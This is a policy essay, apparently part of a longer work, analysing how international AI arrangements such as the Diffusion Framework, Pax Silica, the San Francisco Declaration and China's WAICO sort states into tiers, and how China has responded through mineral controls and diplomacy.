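The two-tier system has existed for as long as Iran has been a party, so it cannot be what changed, but the attacks did change the situation. Inspections are supposed to reassure other governments that a state isn't building a bomb, yet two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran's inspected facilities. Iran had given them reason for suspicion by enriching uranium far beyond what its power reactors needed and failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Still, a lower-tier government might conclude from the attacks that inspections offer little protection once a nuclear power doubts its intentions.

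### Outgrowing a rank

A fixed ratio becomes harder to keep if the lower-ranked state is catching up. Suppose a state starts with 60% of the leader's shipbuilding capacity and grows 5% a year faster. After ten and a half years the two are equal, but the treaty still allows the follower only 60%. Japan was not catching up with American industry nearly that fast. But states act on what they expect to happen, and Japan's Fleet Faction believed that better ships and training could beat a richer opponent.

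Japan was also one of the three strongest naval powers, so only the two states ranked above it could enforce its lower rank. They could threaten little beyond building more ships, and the United States was slow to do that. States that break the NPT's main rule have usually been much weaker than those in the upper tier. During the Cold War they also risked facing both superpowers at once, because the two rivals held the same rank and each had its own reasons to keep other states out of the upper tier.

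Japan has been in the lower tier of both systems. It ratified the NPT in 1976 after six years of hesitation, and it has stayed in despite having the industry and the plutonium to build a bomb. By 1976 it was a democracy under American protection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the treaty. The protection mattered because it gave Japan a way to be safe without nuclear weapons. In 1934, by contrast, Japan's leaders expected to have to fight the United States, whose superiority the naval treaty guaranteed.

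An AI treaty equivalent to the NPT would put the United States and China in the same tier. A US-led agreement that ranked China lower would have the same weakness as the Washington treaty, because it would depend on the restraint of the state most able to leave.

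## What tiers do AI arrangements have now?

No binding treaty yet sorts states into tiers by AI capability. The arrangements in late 2026 are mostly political declarations, and a state's tier depends on which ones it has signed. Stricter rules come from national law, especially the US export controls that limit who may buy advanced chips. As a result, partners' pledges and the restrictions on rivals are usually in separate documents.

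### Military AI

The United States drafted the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, presented it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, and launched a revised version that November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

All the endorsers accept the same ten measures. For example, they should review AI weapons for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working life, and be able to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. They also say they will publish appropriate information about their progress, but nobody checks it. A state that stays out loses little beyond access to the follow-up meetings, the first of which took place in Maryland in March 2024.

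The summit in The Hague was the first in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The series has produced its own declarations, none of which is binding.

| Summit | Text | Who supported it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel; the hosts had not invited Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
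| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea | The United States and China |

Support fell as the texts became more specific. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised the organisers at A Coruña, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called their position a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. The American refusal may have had less to do with the text, since the Trump administration had already declined to sign the statement of a civilian AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

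China's refusal to endorse the Seoul blueprint is also hard to interpret. The blueprint said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and two months later President Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in a meeting with President Biden in Peru. China might have disliked much else in the blueprint. Still, the sequence suggests that a rival may accept a rule in a deal between equals even if it won't join a list of countries endorsing it.

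AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, has far fewer members and gives them much more. Under Pillar I, Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology, including AI and autonomy. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew drones in a joint swarm, retrained the target-detection models during flight, and swapped models.

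No treaty obliges the AUKUS members to share AI under Pillar II, but their export laws allow it. A US exemption that took effect on 1 September 2024 lets approved companies and agencies in the three countries trade most defence technology without individual licences. To qualify, Australia and Britain had to show the US government that their export controls were comparable to its own. Australia made it a crime to pass controlled technology to citizens of most other countries without a permit. Australia therefore had to place new legal restrictions on outsiders to join the inner group, although AUKUS itself imposes nothing on them.

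A lower tier has begun to form around AUKUS. In April 2024, the three governments said they were considering Japan for individual Pillar II projects. In September, they said they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. A state could join a project without entering the licence-free trade zone.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published what became known as the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that sorted every country into one of three groups.

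| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | The United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A national cap, with ways to exceed it |
| Lower | About two dozen states under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Almost none |

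The framework imposed duties on companies that exported American chips or products made with American technology, and no government in any of the groups had agreed to anything.

The middle group's cap used a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

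1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The cap for each country was 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900,

or roughly 50,000 chips. Because the cap counted performance, a country that bought faster chips would have used it up with fewer of them. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so some 22,000 would have filled it. Barnett's estimate that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips puts the cap in the middle of that range. A country at its limit might have trained one frontier model, but it could not have supported several competing developers.

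Buyers in the middle group had several ways to get more:

| Route | Limit (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer each year | 26.9 million | About 1,700, which did not count towards the national cap |
| Government agreement with the United States | Twice the national cap | About 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country by the end of 2027 | About 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

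To double its cap, a middle-group country had to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. A company seeking approval had to meet strict security standards for its data centres and report regularly to the Commerce Department. Large cloud companies from the upper group could also build in middle-group countries, but none could put more than 7% of its AI computing capacity in any one of them. A middle-group country's largest data centres might therefore belong to foreign firms.

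The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run a copy of it.

States in the middle group objected to their rank as much as to the cap. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the UAE, India and Singapore disliked the idea of having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. They had been preferred partners of the United States in other areas. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes India's place in the middle group as restricting it to buying advanced chips under licence.

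The framework also split the European Union, with 10 members in the upper group and 17 in the middle one. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, complained in January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Because goods move freely within the EU's single market, different rules for Germany and Poland would have been awkward to enforce. Poland's place in the middle group was also hard to justify on grounds of alignment with the United States, because Poland was spending a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member.

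The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The allies' complaints were probably only part of the reason. Nvidia and other American companies had lobbied hard against the rule, and President Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce deals for large data centres there. Older licence requirements, including those against China, stayed in place, and the administration negotiated access for other states individually.

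Exporters never had to apply the caps, so nobody knows whether they would have worked or how China would have responded. The episode is better evidence of how partners react to a published ranking. Allies that might have tolerated case-by-case licensing objected to being publicly listed in the second group.

### The Pax Silica Declaration

Pax Silica has no formal tiers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. Seven states signed its founding text: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Australia's Department of Industry published the text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

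The declaration's signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "seek", but the text never uses "shall". They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices, and say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also support cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government with its own laws. The declaration gives no dates or quantities and sets up no body to interpret it. By the measures of Abbott and colleagues, it is low on obligation, precision and delegation.

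The wording of the *Pax Silica Declaration* varies between official copies. The Australian version has the signatories "cooperating on investment security", while the Government of Lithuania's version has "enhancing investment security". Lawyers would have to settle this difference in a treaty, but it hardly matters here because the declaration isn't binding.

The declaration doesn't mention China, but it refers to overcapacity, dumping and "undue access, influence, or control", all common American complaints about Chinese policy. In a conversation recorded in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), Helberg said that the initiative was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". He also blamed China's export controls for a global supply crisis and spoke of "a country" that dumps commodities to ruin its competitors. The Atlantic Council notes that views on China vary within the Trump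 administration and among what it calls the "tech right", some of whom see China as a business opportunity and others as the greatest adversary of the United States. The declaration's vague text may therefore reflect an unsettled policy.

Helberg also said the group could cap its members' dependence on particular suppliers and lower the caps over time. This would be a measurable duty, aimed in practice at Chinese suppliers. The founding declaration refers only to "reducing excessive dependencies" and doesn't define how much is excessive.

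### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and India in February. Most of the next signatories joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 June, when the EU also joined, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records. The number of new signatories that week is uncertain. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives nine, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten, based on a State Department list.

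Sources also differ on how many members Pax Silica has. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 on 25 June, counting the EU as one. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives 26 signatories in late November. Taiwan may account for some of the difference, because it has taken part but is not always listed as a signatory. The Atlantic Council reports eleven founding signatories in December 2025, while the official text names seven. The Council may have included other governments that attended the launch.

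Membership depends more on what a state can contribute than on how close an ally it is. According to the Atlantic Council, Japan and South Korea bring chip manufacturing, Australia brings minerals, Qatar and the UAE bring energy and capital, and Sweden brings mobile network equipment. Bean mentions the criticism that Canada and Mexico are missing, although Canada was in the upper group of the Diffusion Framework. A state that won't sign can still be included if it is useful enough. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, was a partner for several months without signing, and first appears among the members in June.

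Helberg said in January that the group had about 76% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. That figure almost certainly includes Taiwan, which had not signed. Because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the list of signatories is a poor guide to the group's power over a rival.

The published declarations do not prevent a member from joining a rival group, although Washington has drafted a letter on exclusive membership. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the AI organisation that China launched in July 2026.

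### The June statement

At the June summit, the United States also gathered signatures for a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five governments signed it, according to ITIF, which makes it the outermost and loosest layer. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Bahrain signed, for example, but The National did not list Bahrain among the members that same day.

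The statement favours light regulation. It also mentions joint research on energy and minerals, cross-border investment, wider access to computing power, and possible joint exports of AI systems to other countries. Middle East AI News writes that the statement "commits" the signatories to these aims, and MLex uses the same verb. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is more cautious. The governments "express our desire" to pursue light regulation and "support the adoption" of policies that promote innovation, so a government could tighten its AI rules without breaking any promise.

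This layer sets lower security expectations for its signatories than the founding declaration does. The December text refers to protecting technology from outside control, while the June statement's reported aims are mostly about building and selling AI. A state such as Bahrain can therefore associate itself with the American-led group without endorsing its language on dumping or undue influence. For the United States, a long list of signatories helps make American systems the global default, which Helberg described in January as one way to win the AI race.

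### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed a further text at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. Five of these ten states (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle group of the Diffusion Framework less than two years earlier. When states are ranked by alignment, one can evidently rise quickly if the leading state wants its money, engineers or location, and can presumably fall as quickly.

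The San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Helberg had said in January that members needed a shared understanding of both, and that he did not want to learn one day that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. Tulsa Today, a local news site in Oklahoma, reprints the State Department's announcement with the full text.

Its definition of sensitive technologies covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and the means of producing them, if they are essential to AI supply chains and pass one of two tests:

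- Their theft, illicit transfer or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage" over the participants.
- Their unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously endanger the participants' economic and national security.

The text does not say who the hostile actors are. A military advantage is only one way to pass the first test, so a process for refining a scarce metal could pass because of the economic pressure it would allow. The second test does not require a hostile actor. Each government also decides what it has authorised. The Singaporean government could conclude that no ordinary Chinese company is hostile, while the American government could conclude that most are, and both readings would be consistent with the text.

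This flexibility presumably made it easier for ten governments with different ties to China to sign, but it also removes any reassurance the text might have offered a rival. A government that suspects it is one of the hostile actors will find nothing in the declaration to show otherwise, or to explain how it could leave the category. When Britain and France imposed their embargo on the Dutch in 1832, they at least told them what would end it.

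The definition of critical infrastructure is just as wide, covering ports, transport and communications networks, the energy systems they depend on, and the digital platforms that manage them. The signatories say that protecting this infrastructure is "a shared endeavor" and that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This resembles the language of an alliance, but no signatory promises to act if someone attacks or buys another's port.

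The preamble says the governments have "resolved to establish working groups". The State Department's announcement lists five proposed ones:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

The operative text doesn't list these groups, give them powers or set them a deadline. The declaration has no penalties, inspections or procedure for complaints. The signatories did not settle on a name for their subject. The text uses the term "super intelligence", but according to a footnote, this means artificial intelligence for some participants.

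The new text still goes further than the old one. In eleven months, the inner group moved from a general wish to protect sensitive technology to a shared description of what that technology includes, with a plan for officials to work on the details. The ozone agreements moved in the same direction, from a vague convention to precise rules. A working group could produce a list of controlled items or the dependency caps that Helberg mentioned, and members could then write either into national law without another summit. But governments set up many working groups that achieve little, and by late November none of the five had announced any results.

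More signatories may have joined since. Anews, a Turkish news site, cited a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week. The Standard still reported ten signatories in late November, though it may have been repeating the original announcement. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an Italian report from the days after the signing, EU officials had reservations about the vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. The report warns that Europe could end up coordinating restrictions without guaranteed technology or investment in return.

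### What the partners receive

The clearest benefit of joining Pax Silica is help with buying American AI products, for which the Atlantic Council reports that signatories will get "concierge" services. But their companies seem to have no right to sell alongside American ones. Some firms had asked the US government to let trusted foreign suppliers join the groups of companies that bid to export complete AI systems, but non-American companies appear to be ineligible.

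Funding has been slower to arrive. In March 2026, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chips, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). By 17 November, the outlet had found no record of how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A Senate committee had asked for a strategy on Pax Silica, but only in a statement accompanying its budget proposals. Key4biz points out that the San Francisco Declaration itself allocates no funds.

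The partners may have given the strongest evidence of financial commitment so far. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have pledged money from their sovereign wealth funds. A member would still lose less by abandoning a pledge than by abandoning a finished chip plant.

One American project would create tiers among companies. In August, the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would use cryptography and AI to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Qualifying shipments would pass through customs faster, and authorities could concentrate inspections on the rest. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract by mid-November. If the system works, a company without trusted status might face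 delays even if its government had signed every Pax Silica text.

Companies have also begun to offer their own assurances. In February 2026, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a framework designed to meet what Middle East AI News calls Pax Silica's compliance demands. No Pax Silica declaration contains such demands, but G42 needs American chips, and the US government can refuse to license them. A non-binding partnership with no means of enforcement can therefore change a member's behaviour if the leader controls something the member wants.

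The same dependence affects outsiders more severely. The Standard reports that, within a day of the Shenzhen summit, where Trump had met Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. It acted under American law and did not need the other Pax Silica members to agree. The declarations contain vague language about trust, so a rival would have to read the export rules as well to see that it faces restrictions that can change overnight.

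### Eighteen days without access

In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two of Anthropic's AI models for about 18 days. The suspension had only two tiers, domestic and foreign, and made no exception for U.S. allies such as Japan and Britain.

A government that has bought chips can keep using them if the seller cuts off further supply, at least until they break or become obsolete, but it loses the use of a model that runs on the developer's servers as soon as the developer cuts off access. The founding declaration of Pax Silica lists frontier models among the technologies on which partners should work together, and says they will "endeavor" to provide access to the full range of AI technology. That promise to try gave partners no agreed right to the models and no procedure for restoring lost access.

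The suspension lasted only eighteen days, and most users could switch to another model. A ministry or hospital that had built its own systems around one of the two models would have had more trouble. Snyder's concept of the fear of abandonment fits this case well, although no war or treaty was involved. A partner that has lost access once has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier available, whatever it has signed. The Standard reported that, days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Both countries already had close economic ties with China, so the June suspension may not have influenced either decision.

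The arrangements compare as follows, with the membership counts as of the dates given:

| Arrangement | Who is in which tier | What members must do | What members receive | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 endorsers (November 2024); all others outside | Follow ten measures on responsible military use | A place in follow-up meetings | Political statement |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | 35 signatories (February 2026); the United States and China outside | Support 20 principles | A voice in later talks | Political statement |
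| AUKUS Pillar II | Three members; possible partners for single projects | Keep export controls comparable to American ones | Shared AI work and mostly licence-free defence trade | No treaty duty to share AI; binding national export laws |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January to May 2025 | Upper, middle and lower groups | States: nothing. Exporters: respect licences and caps | Upper group: chips without a national cap | Binding US rule, withdrawn before the caps applied |
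| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 signatories at launch, 25 by August 2026, 26 by late November; some partners have not signed | Cooperate on supply chains and investment security, as each sees fit | Help in buying American AI; possible funding | Political statement |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 signatories (June 2026), some outside Pax Silica | Support light regulation and joint projects | Possible access to more computing power | Political statement |
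| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten signatories (15 November 2026) | Accept shared definitions and set up working groups | A part in shaping later rules | Political statement |
| Suspension of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Domestic users; all foreign users, including allies | Nothing | Domestic users: continued access | No agreement involved; access simply stopped |

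## Has the tiering of AI partners made China escalate?

On 6 March 2023, Xi Jinping told political advisers from China's business associations that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He seldom criticised the United States by name in public, and state media printed the remark. But he was explaining a weak economy to businesspeople, so he had a reason to blame foreigners whether or not he believed the accusation.

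The speech came almost three years before Pax Silica. Five months before the speech, the US government had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it had since persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of their own machines. The complaint of encirclement is therefore older than the partnership. Pax Silica can have made China escalate only if China's behaviour changed after the partnership began, in ways that the chip controls do not explain.

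### Minerals in return for chips

China has mostly responded to the chip controls by restricting minerals, because it dominates their supply. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and about 80% of the world's natural graphite.

In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules on chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. That October, the US Commerce Department widened its own controls. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules covered less capable chips and more kinds of machines, and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale to China. Three days after the US announcement, China announced new licence requirements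 for graphite exports. The United States tightened its controls again on 2 December 2024, and the next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

China's next restriction came on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, when it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements. These metals go into the magnets in cars, missiles and electronics. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The licence requirement applied to buyers everywhere, so Japanese and European carmakers also ran short of magnets, although their governments had not imposed the tariffs.

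In May 2025, the United States and China agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs. Days later, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world might break American export law. China's commerce ministry demanded a correction, but the Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend* reports that China went ahead with lifting the retaliatory measures it had promised to remove.

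On 29 September 2025, the United States introduced the affiliates rule (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Export restrictions had covered only companies that the US government listed by name, and the rule extended them to any company at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October, China added more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese material. Buyers who wanted rare earths for advanced chips, or for AI with military uses, would face case-by-case review. Ten days is a short time to draft rules this broad, so the Chinese government had probably prepared them earlier and used the affiliates rule as the occasion to announce them.

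### The Busan truce and its renewal

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China did the same with its October controls. According to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025), China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, and the United States dropped plans for a 100% tariff. China separately suspended its 2024 minerals ban until 27 November 2026. Braumiller Law Group's *Trade Alert President Trump Signed An Executive Order* (2025) reports that, among other exchanges, the United States suspended fees on Chinese ships and China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

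The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit part of the bargain, in which the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying minerals.

Six weeks after Busan, the United States launched Pax Silica. American officials presented it as a way to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on a supplier that could use its position as a threat. China had just made such a threat, so at this stage Chinese retaliation helped to bring about the partnership.

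As Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to extend their one-year truce to 10 January 2027, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*. China's ministries published the formal notices on 9 November. The ministries kept the October 2025 rare-earth controls and a 24% tariff on American goods suspended, but continued to charge a 10% tariff. The United States extended 178 tariff exclusions for Chinese goods the same day.

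The new term was only two months, and each side was already complaining about the other. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and a former American official told The National that some in the US government thought China had promised too much and delivered too little. China objected to new US sanctions on two of its companies over oil shipments to Cuba.

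### An organisation China had already proposed

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

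The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives a fuller list of WAICO's planned activities. It is to help members exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national AI strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Neither account mentions a limit on members' AI development, an inspection system or a ban on joining other groups. Unlike Pax Silica's declarations, WAICO's founding text is a treaty, but a treaty that creates an organisation can be binding and still require little of its members.

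China has made some specific but modest offers of its own. According to the foreign ministry's transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, AI centres with six regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If the training places went only to WAICO's other members, each would get about 27 a year.

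Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists the first signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. None of the 29 had been in the upper group of the withdrawn AI Diffusion Framework, and about 20 had been in its middle group. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that the Chinese foreign ministry invited more states to join in October. By November, The Standard counted 37 members and Klerk.ru 38 signatories. Klerk.ru also reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but the Russian government's decree approving it took effect on the same date, so the site may have confused the two.

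WAICO probably did not begin as a reply to Pax Silica, though it looks like one. China first proposed it in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, five months before Pax Silica existed. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. Guterres was a guest at the launch and had reason to be polite, but the 2023 text already opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI.

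The states signed at China's main AI conference, which is held in Shanghai every July, so the timing is only weak evidence that the second Pax Silica summit, three weeks earlier, made China act sooner. Pax Silica may still have affected how hard China recruited members and which governments accepted.

### The letter on exclusive membership

In August 2026, journalists reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling its partners, the 35 signatories of June's AI Opportunity Statement, that they could not belong to both groups. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) describes the letter as a warning against joining initiatives whose requirements the United States considers incompatible with its own. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied on 19 August that countries had the right to choose their partners, and that China "firmly opposes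 forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI".

It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, had the most obvious reason to worry about it. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had said in Shanghai in July that WAICO could become a leading international institution. In late November, The Standard still described Kazakhstan as straddling the two groups, so the country had not chosen between them, whatever it told American officials in private. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and has tried since independence to balance them with Western partners.

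An exclusivity rule would change what membership means. In this invented example, four states can join an American group, a Chinese group or both, and each gains something from either:

| State | Value of the American group | Value of the Chinese group | Free choice | Exclusive membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | Both | American |
| B | 4 | 3 | Both | American |
| C | 3 | 4 | Both | Chinese |
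| D | 1 | 6 | Both | Chinese |

With a free choice, all four belong to both groups and differ only in how much each group matters to them. The rule splits them into two blocs of two, so the American group loses half its members, including C, which had been a fairly willing partner. The rule also gives the two sides a reason to outbid each other, because China could win B by offering slightly more than one extra unit of value.

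China also learns more from each signature if joining the American group means giving up the Chinese one. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain state is ready to act against it. Such a state would join the American group with probability 0.9. If membership is open, a state that only wants to trade with everybody would join with probability 0.8, so a signature raises China's estimate only to 22%. If membership is exclusive, the trading state might join with probability 0.4, and a signature raises the estimate to 36%.

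The American worry behind the letter has some basis, because a government that receives advanced American technology and also belongs to an organisation for exchanging AI technology with China could pass some of it on. But export licences can deal with that risk directly, by controlling the chips and how the buyer uses them, without making a government choose between the two groups.

### Talks between the two strongest powers

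While the two groups competed for members, their leaders, the United States and China, began to deal with each other directly. During Xi's September visit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the two presidents had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", although the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, which Lianhe Zaobao quotes, still calls the subject AI.

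The incident channel is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the channel was not yet working in mid-November and that senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly. Bessent said the two sides would use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

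Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi saying more generally that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent was describing an understanding between the presidents, not a session of the promised dialogue.

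The Chinese government objects to other states' rankings but seems comfortable with one that puts it at the top. In June 2026, its spokesperson Mao Ning said AI was "not the exclusive domain of major powers" (Global Times, *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers*, 2026). In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, described China and the United States as the "first tier" of AI countries, able and obliged to manage the technology together. Japan's delegates made a similar demand for equal status in 1935, when they asked for equal naval limits. Talks between equals can satisfy a government that wants such recognition, whereas one that fears attack would need the threat itself to shrink.

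### Two announcements in two days

On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the non-binding San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November, the Commerce Department released a binding rule on chip access. China responded to the declaration and the rule one day apart.

Asked about the declaration on 16 November, Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to the Chinese wording carried by the business news outlet Yicai. Asked whether the declaration would affect the leaders' meeting, she said only that the two sides were in contact about it. She did not threaten anything or demand that the signatories withdraw. The 2023 initiative already contained very similar language, and Lin Jian had opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference"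 on the day of the WAICO signing, according to the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*.

The chip rule closes a gap in the earlier controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that the Diffusion Framework used. In Nvidia's H100 chips, that is

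12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the limit is about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. That is only 1.5% of the three-year cap that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed a middle-group country. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. It can also apply to chips that are already installed if the owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

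A lot of Chinese computing depended on this gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips.

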